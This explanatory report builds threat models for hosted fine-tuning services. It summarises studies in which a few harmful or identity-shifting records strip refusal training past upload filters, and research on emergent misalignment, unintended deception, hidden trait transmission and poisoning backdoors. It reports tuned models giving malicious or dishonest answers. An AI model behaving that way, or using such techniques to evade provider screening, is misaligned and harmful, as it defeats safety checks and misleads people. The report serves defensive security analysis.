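# Threat models for hosted fine-tuning services: who uploads the data, what the provider can see, and which attacks are realistic

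## How hosted fine-tuning works and what a threat model has to state

Fine-tuning trains an already trained AI model further on a small set of examples so that it does one job better. In a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads the examples, and the company that hosts the model (the provider) trains a copy of the model on its own machines. The customer then uses the tuned model over the internet without ever receiving a copy of it. Most customers have ordinary reasons for buying this service. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a tuned model needs shorter prompts, which saves money at scale, and a small tuned model can replace a larger, more expensive one on a narrow task.

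A threat model is a written account of who might misuse a system, what they can do, what the defender can see and what each side knows. Engineers write one before they choose defences, because a defence that stops one attacker may not stop another.

### What tuning changes in a model

A large language model uses a very long list of numbers, its weights, to predict what comes next in a text. The first round of training, mostly on text from the web, gives the model its knowledge and leaves it as likely to continue a harmful text as a harmless one. Developers then train it again to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests (refusal training). According to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the two most common techniques are instruction tuning, which uses example instructions with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human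 feedback, which uses people's judgements of which answers are better.

So a refusal is a learned habit, and it sits in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. A customer's training job changes those weights. Each training example, or record, usually holds standing instructions $s_i$, a user's message $u_i$ and the desired answer $a_i$. With $\theta$ for the current weights and $m$ for the number of records, training looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the desired answers as probable as possible:

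$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log \Pr(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

No term in that sum rewards the model for keeping its refusal behavior. That behavior persists only if the records happen not to disturb it or the provider adds something to the procedure to protect it.

Many services freeze the original weights and train a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to one of the model's large weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, this reduction makes training faster and more affordable.

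The formula describes tuning on example answers, one of three methods with settings in OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, the technical reference for its service. Developers call this method supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends it for getting a desired style and content more reliably. In preference tuning, the customer supplies two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no example answers. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a procedure for scoring answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader and trains the model to favor the higher-scoring ones. The customer's intentions then lie largely in the grader, so a threat model that covers only the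 records is incomplete.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which most of the early research used. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the service closes to new organisations on May 7, 2026. From July 2, organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days cannot start new jobs, and from January 6, 2027, no one can. Models that customers have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, so a provider can have tuned models to monitor long after it has stopped making them. Other companies are expanding. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service in which the customer writes the training loop, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and the rewards, and the company supplies the machines.

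### One job from upload to use

Suppose an insurer wants a model to answer claims letters in its house style. It pairs 1,000 old letters with the replies its staff sent, and each pair becomes one record. The fine-tuning job then goes through six stages.

1. Upload. The insurer sends the provider a file of records and names the model it wants to tune. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* requires a particular text format, which differs between example answers and preference pairs.
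2. Data screening. The provider runs software over the file to look for forbidden content, and may reject the job.
3. Training. The provider's machines adjust the weights, or an adapter, over one or more passes through the records.
4. Pre-deployment test. The provider puts harmful requests to the tuned model and looks at the answers before the customer may use it.
5. Hosting. The tuned model goes onto the provider's servers, and the insurer gets an address to send prompts to.
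6. Use. The insurer's staff or its own customers send prompts, and the provider's servers return answers.

Providers differ in how much of stages 2 and 4 they carry out; Microsoft does both. Customers see a simpler process, which OpenAI describes in four steps: build a dataset, upload it, create the job, and evaluate the result. In that last step, the customer checks whether the model does their task.

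In this report, $M$ is the base model, $D$ is the customer's dataset and $M_D$ is the tuned model. The harmful share $p$ is the fraction of records in $D$ that are harmful, so if ten of the insurer's 1,000 records were harmful, $p$ would be 0.01. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds its threat model around $p$. It includes $p = 0$ as a special case, since even innocent data can weaken a model's refusals.

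They also measured the effect of raising $p$. They safety-trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model themselves, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 records that mixed a harmless task, classifying the sentiment of sentences, with a varying share of harmful material. As $p$ rose, harmful answers became much more common, but accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed. A customer who had included harmful records by accident and tested only the task would notice nothing wrong.

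However, $p$ alone doesn't specify how many harmful records an attack uses. Ten harmful records give $p = 1$ in a dataset of ten and $p = 0.001$ in a dataset of 10,000, and screening for them is a very different task in the two cases. A usable threat model states both $p$ and the number of harmful records.

### Why the base model's safety record does not carry over

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues took the position of an ordinary OpenAI customer. They could upload records and choose the number of training passes, while OpenAI screened the uploads, ran the training and kept the weights. To measure the effect, the team collected 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of 11 categories of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

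Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current commercial model, on ten openly harmful records raised that rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Using a hundred records raised it only slightly further, to 91.8%, and OpenAI's screening flagged none of them. The rate was lower for Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone can download, reaching 50.0% after ten records and 80.0% after a hundred.

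The team then tried ten records that changed the model's stated identity and contained nothing openly harmful. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0% to 87.3%. Neither OpenAI's public moderation tool nor GPT-4, acting as judge, flagged any of the records, so the dataset had $p = 0$ by every filter the team tried. It still did almost as much damage as the openly harmful one. This is a problem for the notation as well as for the provider, because $p$ depends on who judges the records.

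The test instructions did not overlap with the openly harmful training records, so the model had not simply memorised some bad answers. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by members of the same team, suggests that tuning had removed a general restraint and exposed behaviour that was already there. This fits the numbers, since ten examples seem too few to teach a model the contents of 11 categories of harm.

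These figures are now out of date. Huang and colleagues recount that providers including OpenAI and Google responded to the first wave of studies by filtering uploads more seriously, and OpenAI's shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo was October 23, 2026. The measure also has a limit that matters for the rest of this report, because a score of 5 shows only that an answer clearly broke the usage policy, not that it would have helped anyone commit a crime. The asymmetry between building safety training and undoing it has lasted. Developers put thousands or millions of examples into that training, and a customer needed ten to undo much of it.

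A provider could repeat the safety training after every job. Huang and colleagues give two reasons why providers usually don't: it is too expensive to run for each request, and it may spoil the customisation the customer paid for. Each job therefore produces a new model, $M_D$, and tests of $M$ are weak evidence of how it behaves. A threat model written for $M$ covers people who type prompts but not people who change the weights, so a fine-tuning service needs its own.

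### The parts of a threat model

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general scheme in which a threat model states the attacker's objectives, access and knowledge, and the defender's objectives, access and auxiliary resources, such as a stock of known harmful examples. It distinguishes four kinds of attacker access: inserting records into someone else's training data, editing weights directly, publishing a doctored adapter for others to download, and using a hosted service where the attacker can only upload data and observe the output. A study that assumes the attacker can edit weights directly may be sound but still not apply to a hosted service.

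Their scheme has no separate entry for the attacker's budget, and it groups what a defender can inspect with what a defender can alter under "access". For a hosted service it is better to list these two separately, because a provider may store a customer's records but have promised not to read them, or may read them but have no good way to act on what it finds. These changes make eight entries, which the table fills in for the 2023 test on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

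| Part | What to write down | The test by Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Who uploads the data, who wrote it, who runs the training | A customer who wrote or chose every record; OpenAI |
| Goals | What each side wants | Customer: a model that no longer refuses. OpenAI: useful tuning with refusals intact |
| Access | What the attacker can touch | Records and the number of passes; no weights |
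| Budget | Money, records, time, number of attempts | Ten records and under $0.20 for the smallest job |
| Knowledge | What each side knows about the other | The customer knows that OpenAI screens uploads, but not how strictly |
| What the defender sees | Data, tuned model, traffic | All three pass through OpenAI's machines |
| What the defender may change | Data, training procedure, release of the model, answers | OpenAI could reject records, alter the training or withhold the model |
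| Success for each side | A measure and a threshold | Customer: a high harmfulness rate. OpenAI: no threshold given |

Studies leave the last row incomplete more often than any other. Huang and colleagues propose two conditions for the defender. The tuned model should stay low in harmfulness after training on the customer's data, and it should do the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defence. A working service also needs a ceiling on the false positive rate (the fraction of harmless jobs or conversations that a check wrongly flags). Without one, a provider could meet the first condition by rejecting every customer.

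A threat model's measure of success also has to match the attacker's goal. Huang and colleagues imagine a customer who fine-tunes a model to get the provider into legal trouble, which would take only one quotable answer. An attacker who wants working instructions for a crime needs correct answers, and a harmfulness rate does not measure correctness.

### Hosted tuning beside prompting and open weights

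Hosted fine-tuning differs from two related cases. In the first, people can only send prompts to a hosted model, and attackers look for wording that gets around its refusals. In the second, the developer publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train with no provider watching. Huang and colleagues compare the cases by who controls the original safety training (alignment), the fine-tuning, the deployment and the use.

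| Who controls | Hosted fine-tuning | Prompting alone | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Tuning | Provider and customer, each in part | Provider | User |
| Deployment | Provider | Provider | User |
| Use | Customer | Customer | User |

Hosted fine-tuning differs from prompting alone only in the tuning row. The customer picks the data, while the provider picks the algorithm and most settings and may filter the records. Services like Tinker give customers much of this control by letting them write their own loss and rewards. With open weights, the developer can influence events only before release, and Huang and colleagues are pessimistic about defence in that setting.

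The table shows who has control, which is a poor guide to what each party can see. It assigns use to the customer alone because the customer decides what to ask. But every prompt goes to the provider's servers and every answer comes from them. Huang and colleagues rely on this fact when they argue that the provider could not deny liability for a harmful answer. Whoever runs those servers can read the traffic and block some of it, within the limits of what the company has promised its customers.

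The three cases also differ in what the provider can see. When people only send prompts, the provider sees the traffic, but there is no customer dataset. The developer of an open-weight model sees neither the data that users train on nor what they ask afterwards. The provider of a fine-tuning service can see the dataset $D$ before training, the fine-tuned model $M_D$ before release, and the conversations after release, all tied to one paying account. It can also compare $M_D$ with the original model $M$.

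Stanford HAI's brief argues that fine-tuning interfaces bring closed models much closer to open ones in risk. That was a fair summary of what a customer could get out of the model in 2023. But unlike a user of an open-weight model, a customer of a fine-tuning service has to get a dataset through screening, the tuned model through testing, and then a series of requests through whatever monitoring the provider runs. The brief's comparison holds fully only if the provider does none of these checks.

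## Recording what the customer controls and what it costs

In the threat model for the 2023 test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the access entry said that the customer controlled the records and the number of passes but had no access to the weights. Providers differ in what they let customers set, and in the past year some have closed their services while others have added tuning methods. The entry should therefore be based on the provider's current documentation and include a date.

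### Two published assumptions about training settings

Papers disagree about what the customer controls, so copying the entry from an earlier one is risky. Huang and colleagues assume that customers choose the data but do not control the training process or its hyperparameters, the settings that govern how training runs. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, let the attacker control those settings, including the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights.

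The documentation contradicts the first assumption and partly supports the second. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a customer can set the number of passes, the adapter size and a multiplier on Google's recommended learning rate. For Amazon's Nova models, AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) lists one to five passes, a learning rate multiplier and a number of warm-up steps, during which the rate rises to its full value. The customer therefore controls several settings, but has less control than Youstra and colleagues assume, because the multiplier only scales a rate that the provider has picked. The survey's assumption did not fit OpenAI in 2023 either, since Qi and colleagues could choose the number of passes. It is entirely wrong for Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, where the customer writes the training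 loop.

The learning rate can act as a safety control, as Huang and colleagues' experiment illustrates. They say they chose a rate of 0.00001 partly because it would teach the model its task without making it much more harmful. They add that this makes a small rate attractive to a mainstream provider. A provider that lets customers multiply the rate loses some of that protection, and a defence tested only at the default rate has not been shown to work at higher ones.

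A rough bound shows how the settings combine. With Adam-type optimisers, the usual algorithms for turning errors into weight changes, one step moves each trained number by about the learning rate $\eta$ at most. Over $E$ passes through $m$ records in batches of $B$, the total movement of any one number $\theta_j$ is then roughly limited by

$$|\Delta\theta_j| \lesssim \eta \cdot \frac{E\,m}{B}$$

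Doubling both the learning rate and the number of passes allows a model's weights to move four times as far. That distance doesn't measure harm, since a small change in the right weights can remove a model's refusals. Still, a provider that has tested its defence at one setting knows little about how well it works when the weights can move four times as far.

A study can also make its attacker too strong by training for more passes than the service allows. Huang and colleagues trained for 20 passes on their own machines, but Nova allows at most five, so no single Nova job can reproduce a result that depends on 20 passes.

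How much a wrong assumption about the customer's access matters depends on whether the study tests a defence or an attack. A defence that holds when the attacker controls the learning rate also holds against a customer who can't change it. An attack carries over only if real customers have at least the access that the study assumed. Youstra and colleagues were testing defences, so giving the attacker too much access was the safer error. Huang and colleagues' assumption gives the attacker too little, so a defence tested under it could look stronger than it is.

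### The other choices

The base model limits what a misuse attacker can gain. If tuning mainly removes a restraint, as the Stanford HAI brief suggests, the tuned model's harmful answers will be about as competent as the base model's knowledge allows. The access entry should name the exact model version and the tuning method, because providers don't offer every method for every model. The price list in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* includes only supervised tuning for Gemini 2.5 Pro, supervised and preference tuning for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and supervised and reinforcement tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

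With reinforcement tuning, the entry must also describe the grader. Google Cloud lets a customer combine up to 16 weighted reward functions of four types: matching the answer against a reference text, scoring by a Gemini model that follows the customer's rubric, running the customer's Python code in a sandbox, and sending the answers to a web address where the customer's program scores them. Amazon lets the customer choose custom code or a model acting as judge, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. A reviewer can see fairly directly from a reference text or a rubric what the customer is rewarding. This is harder with a scoring program at a web address, because the job request contains only the address and the rule can change while training runs.

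Both OpenAI and Google let a customer tune a model that is already tuned. OpenAI accepts the name of an earlier tuned model as the base model for a new job. Google allows further supervised tuning after supervised tuning, and reinforcement tuning after either kind. The second job then starts from $M_{D_1}$, whose refusals may already be weaker than those of $M$. The harmful share and the number of harmful records in the latest upload therefore don't describe everything the customer has trained into the model, and a limit on the size of one dataset doesn't cap the total across jobs. For a chain of jobs, the threat model should state how many jobs the customer may run and give $p$ and the record count for each dataset.

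Many services also give customers access to intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. OpenAI saves a full, usable model after each pass through the training data and keeps the last three. Google gives each checkpoint its own address, unless the customer asks for only the last one. Customers of Amazon's reinforcement service can stop the job at a chosen checkpoint. One training job can therefore produce several models, and a pre-deployment test of the final one is weak evidence of how a version from two passes earlier behaves. The access entry should count every version that the customer can send prompts to.

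The last choice to record is whether the customer can download anything. A supervised job on Gemini returns an address on Google's servers, so Google can access every prompt. Downloading the full weights would end that access and make this an open-weight case. If the customer can download only an adapter, it is of little use without the base weights, which the provider keeps when the model is closed. When the base model is open-weight, anyone can download those weights, so the adapter is as good as the whole tuned model.

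### Who can start a job in December 2026

Only a shrinking group of existing customers can still start a fine-tuning job at OpenAI. OpenAI shut out newcomers on May 7, 2026 and inactive customers on July 2, and it will stop accepting new jobs on January 6, 2027. An attacker who wants to tune an OpenAI model there now needs access to an organisation with a record of use, either as a long-standing customer or by taking over such a customer's account.

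OpenAI is also retiring the base models. GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, the only model listed in its reinforcement fine-tuning guide, are scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026, along with their tuned versions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini follow on January 14, 2027, and their tuned versions stop on the same day, so a model tuned just before the January 6 deadline will run for little more than a week. Under OpenAI's general policy, some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models, but its guides don't list it as tunable.

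OpenAI's notice gives no reason for closing the service. The deprecations page opens with a statement that OpenAI retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, but that statement is about models, not fine-tuning. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer guessed that the company wanted to save money. Nothing OpenAI has published there supports a safety or financial motive.

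Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud and sets its own dates for ending fine-tuning and shutting down tuned models. In a post last updated in February, Microsoft (2026) gave new customers until March 31, 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Existing customers could keep training GPT-4o until at least the end of September, and their tuned versions run until March 31, 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI shuts down its own. For GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, training ends when Microsoft retires the base model, and tuned versions run for another year. Microsoft also offers reinforcement tuning of GPT-5, but only in a private preview that many subscriptions do not include. A threat model for "fine-tuning GPT-4.1" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the company that runs the training.

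Google's service is open to ordinary cloud customers. By default, every Google Cloud project can run at least one tuning job at a time, and customers can ask for a higher quota. The price list includes Gemini models and open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Reinforcement tuning covers Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

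Amazon has two services. One of them, Bedrock, offers ready-made models over the internet. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova models, several Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic built Claude 3 Haiku and Amazon runs the fine-tuning, so here too the developer and the provider are different companies. The model dates from March 2024, and Google's price list already marks it as deprecated, so customers may not be able to fine-tune it for much longer. Bedrock's reinforcement tuning supports Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B.

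SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building and running models, concentrates on open-weight models. In March, AWS added models with up to 120 billion parameters and offered all three tuning methods for them (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). In June, it added multi-turn reinforcement tuning, meant for agents that carry out a task in several steps (*Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization*, 2026). Customers can tune Nova Lite 2.0 and three open-weight models this way.

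Tinker gives the customer more control than the other services do. A threat model written for December 2026 should use the early studies of OpenAI's service as evidence of how fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but base its access entry on a service that an attacker can still join.

### Working out the budget

Providers of supervised tuning usually charge per token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. They multiply the tokens in the dataset by the number of passes. If $c$ is the price per million training tokens and $L$ is the average length of a record in tokens, one job costs

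$$C = \frac{E \cdot m \cdot L}{1{,}000{,}000} \cdot c$$

*No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the few threat models with explicit limits. The attacker controls the data completely but can train on at most 5,000 records of up to 1,000 tokens each. One pass over the data is therefore at most 5 million tokens, which would cost $125 at the paper's January 2025 price for OpenAI of $25 per million tokens.

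The paper justifies its 5,000-record limit by cost, saying that 10,000 examples can easily cost more than $1,000. At 1,000 tokens a record, 10,000 examples cost $250 a pass, so exceeding $1,000 would take more than four passes or much longer records. The paper's own GPT-4o test used longer records than it had assumed, with 1,000 records totaling 3.3 million tokens, or about 3,300 tokens each, and one pass cost about $85. This doesn't undermine the experiment, but the limit is a choice about how much an attacker would spend, and a determined attacker could spend more.

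Providers' limits are much higher. OpenAI accepts up to 50,000 examples for reinforcement tuning, and AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* allows 20,000 prompts. Kazdan and colleagues cite a limit of 4 MB at a time for Google, but Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini 2.5 allows a 1 GB training file and up to 10 million text examples. At roughly four characters a token, 1 GB is about 250 million tokens. One pass on Gemini 2.5 Flash would then cost about $1,250, so most attackers would reach the limit of their budget before the limit on file size.

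Prices also vary widely between models. The table shows what Kazdan and colleagues' 5 million tokens would cost at their OpenAI figure and at Google's list prices.

| Base model | Price per million training tokens | One pass | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o at OpenAI, January 2025 | $25 | $125 | $375 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $25 | $125 | $375 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $10 | $50 | $150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5 | $25 | $75 |
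| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $3 | $15 | $45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B at Google | $0.67 | $3.35 | $10.05 |

From Gemini 3 onwards, Google charges 1.5 times the base model's price for prompts to a tuned model and for its answers. A tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash costs $2.25 per million input tokens and $13.50 per million output tokens at the standard global rate. A thousand prompts of 200 tokens, each with a 1,000-token answer, would cost about $14.

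The formula doesn't fit reinforcement tuning, because the model writes the answers during training. Google charges for the tokens in the training phase. If that phase covers eight 1,000-token answers to each of 200 prompts, a pass uses 1.6 million tokens and costs $16 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Other providers also bill for grading. Microsoft automatically pauses a reinforcement job when training and grading together reach $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further cost limit. The pause protects customers from surprise bills, but it would hardly hinder an attacker, because $5,000 is 40 times the cost of Kazdan and colleagues' single pass.

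Honest customers pay the same prices as attackers. The insurer with 1,000 letters, at 1,000 tokens a record and three passes, would pay $30 to tune Gemini 3.5 Flash. A provider that raised prices enough to deter a misuse attacker would lose the insurer first. The budget entry is still useful because an attack that needs many tries costs the price of one job multiplied by the number of attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues' threat model also assumes that the provider runs a moderation filter over the data and refuses to train if the filter blocks more than 15% of the records. A dataset of 5,000 records could therefore contain up to 750 flagged records and still be accepted. The 15% is their guess. They report that OpenAI's policy was to fail training when too many records violated its rules, but that OpenAI did not publish the threshold.

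Their measurements give the guess some support. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 9.8% of an ordinary public dataset that the team considered harmless. If OpenAI had used that tool at the same sensitivity, any threshold below about 10% would have rejected that dataset. But OpenAI may have used a different filter for training jobs, which would change both the share of flagged records and the sensible threshold. A threat model that uses the 15% figure should label it as an assumption and show how its conclusion changes at, say, 1%, where only 50 flagged records could pass. The threshold also applies to flagged records rather than harmful ones, so it does not directly limit $p$.

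### What the service sends back

Everything a service returns to an honest customer also reaches an attacker. Google shows a summary of the dataset and reports tuning metrics while the job runs. It can also report performance on a separate validation set, which indicates how well the model handles records outside its training data. SageMaker lets a customer inspect the steps an agent took and the reward it earned. Customers need this information to tell whether their job is working, and an attacker can use it for the same purpose.

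Rejections also give the customer information. When a tuned OpenAI model fails its safety checks, OpenAI tells the customer which of 13 categories fell short and suggests using the results to decide where to improve the training data. Thirteen separate verdicts can combine in up to 8,192 ways, compared with two for a bare yes or no. That is an upper limit because the verdicts are surely related, but a detailed message can still reveal much more. However, if the insurer's model failed because of a few abusive letters from policyholders, a bare refusal would leave its staff guessing at the cause.

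The threat model should list each item the service returns, how detailed it is and when the customer receives it. Timing is easy to overlook when the customer hosts the grader. Google sends the model's candidate answers to that grader for scoring during training, so the customer receives them before anyone can test the finished model.

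## Identifying who uploads the data, who wrote it and what they want

A fine-tuning job involves up to three parties, which papers often merge into one "user". The account holder uploads the dataset and starts the job. The author wrote the records, and may be an employee, a stranger whose text ended up in the file, or another AI model. The prompter sends requests to the tuned model. At the insurer, the company holds the account, policyholders and staff wrote the letters, and the prompters could be staff or the public.

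Each party can be honest or hostile, which gives eight combinations. Suppose everyone involved in making the insurer's model is honest, but tuning has weakened its refusals. If only claims staff can prompt it, the weakness matters little, because they rarely ask for anything harmful. If the insurer opens the model to the public through a chat window, a stranger can exploit the weakness without touching the data. If instead a stranger planted some of the letters, the insurer is a victim, so vetting the insurer would not help.

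The six cases below cover the combinations that matter most for a hosted service.

| Case | Goal | Harmful share $p$ they control | Can they query the tuned model? | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful customer | A model that does the task | All of it, and they keep it at 0 | Yes | The customer's users, and anyone a prompter targets |
| Customer with uncleaned data | The same | All of it, but they don't know its value | Yes | The same people |
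| Honest customer with poisoned data | Customer: the task. Author: a planted behavior | The author controls only the planted records | Customer: yes. Author: only if the product is open to them | The customer and its users |
| Misuse attacker | Help that the provider forbids | All of it, from 0 to 1 | Yes | People outside the service |
| Customer who ships a harmful model | Money, or harm at a distance | All of it, from 0 to 1 | Yes, and so can their users | Those users or the people they target |
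| Holder of a stolen account | Forbidden help under someone else's name | All of it in new jobs | Until the owner or provider notices | The account's owner and people outside |

### Innocent data that weakens refusals

A customer who checks every record can still end up with a model that refuses less. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 records by hand to confirm that none touched on a safety topic, then translated them into eight more languages. They tuned six open-weight models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on this data. They compared 357 models, counting repeat runs and different settings, on 440 harmful requests, asked both in English and in the language of the training data.

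Gemma-3-1B often complied with twice as many harmful requests after tuning. Gemma-3-4B barely changed after tuning on the English records, but after tuning on the Portuguese version, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. Testing it only in English would have missed this increase, because tuning it on other languages generally made it comply less in English. Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests in almost every language, but it also complied with fewer harmless ones, so tuning may have damaged it.

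*SafeTune* (2026) describes a job closer to what a real customer might run, in which Llama-3.2-3B was fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors to make a clinical assistant. The model's score on medical questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medically tuned models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall difference. Seven of the 14 broke safety rules less often. But these were finished models from several developers, some of whom may have added safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the medical tuning.

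*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also found that ordinary innocent data did little to weaken safety. The team used the same 330 harmful instructions and five-point scale as Qi and colleagues, but reported the average score. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.18 before tuning. Training on all of Alpaca or Dolly, two popular instruction datasets, raised that to 1.38 and 1.61 respectively, and training on 100 random records from either left it at about 1.2. The severe damage described in the title came from records the team picked on purpose, so it is evidence of what an attacker could do.

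For the careful customer, a threat model should give a range of outcomes for a named model and language. One tuning run is not enough to find that range. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a project by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends tuning and testing several times across the settings that customers can choose.

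### Uncleaned data and emergent misalignment

Many customers tune on data they have collected but not read. Bad records in that data can weaken refusals, and a narrow fault can make the model behave badly in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

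Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, then scored its answers to 44 unrelated prompts for malicious intent or for promoting illegal or unethical acts. Every dataset of wrong advice caused the effect. For example, a model trained on bad car-repair advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The matching datasets of correct advice did not cause the effect.

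A version of GPT-4o without refusal training became misaligned in much the same way. Emergent misalignment is therefore more than a loss of refusals, and a provider that tests only whether a tuned model refuses harmful requests could miss it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies across test questions, so a test with only a few questions could miss it.

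Wang and colleagues tested how many bad records it takes to misalign a model by keeping the dataset at 6,000 records and varying the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the records (1,500) gave subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% (4,500) contained insecure code. Most honest customers would not collect that many bad records by accident.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a far lower threshold using a different measure. They mixed wrong medical answers into an ordinary instruction dataset, then tested whether the tuned model would contradict its own beliefs under pressure, for example by telling customers that a harmful product was safe. With 1% bad data, about 100 records in 10,000, the honesty score fell 25% below that of the untuned model for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% below for Llama-3.1-8B. On a separate test of deception, Qwen got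 worse with 2% bad data, while Llama showed no clear change below 30%. General ability stayed about the same, so testing the task alone would again fail to detect the problem.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also puts the dangerous range at 1% to 5%, and adds that cleaning the data reduces dishonesty but doesn't eliminate it. This is weak confirmation, because the report and Hu and colleagues' paper come from the same laboratory in Shanghai. The thresholds of 1% and 25% don't contradict each other, since a model can become less honest well before it recommends crimes such as bank robbery. A threat model that gives a harmless level of $p$ should name the misbehavior and the base model it applies to.

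Who wrote the bad records may also matter. Wang and colleagues found that natural human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that tuning on human-written web documents about villains, domination and harmful acts did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model generated from the same content did. The two datasets differed in format as well as authorship, so either could explain the result. An insurer that tunes on its old letters is probably in less danger than one that asks a model to write its training data.

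Records written by a model can carry a fault that no reader would see. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned and had it produce sequences of numbers. Training on those sequences could pass on the misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A customer who uses synthetic data should therefore list the model that wrote it as an author.

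Prompters can also become authors if a customer retrains its model on conversations that users liked. Hu and colleagues simulated a therapy chatbot in which some users wanted approval for harmful wishes, such as returning to heavy drinking, and retrained the model on the highest-rated conversations. The deception rate was 27.9% with no such users, 30.5% with 10% and 28.8% with 20%, which suggests that differences this small are partly noise. The increase was clearer when every user wanted such approval, with a rate of 36.5%. Here $p$ depends on the customer's users, none of whom has an account with the provider.

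Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with little training in the one case they tried. They took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps on secure code, with four records per step. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. An honest customer who notices the problem can try the same fix.

### Poisoned data

In a poisoning case, the author is hostile but the account holder is not. The author gets some records into a dataset that the customer will use, perhaps by publishing them where the customer collects text. Li and colleagues call this the most common attack assumption in the literature. Unlike a customer, the attacker can't choose settings, see the provider's error messages, or query the tuned model unless the customer opens it to the public. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such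 as a name.

Attackers may need only a few hundred records. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. The number of harmful records can therefore matter more than $p$ for poisoning.

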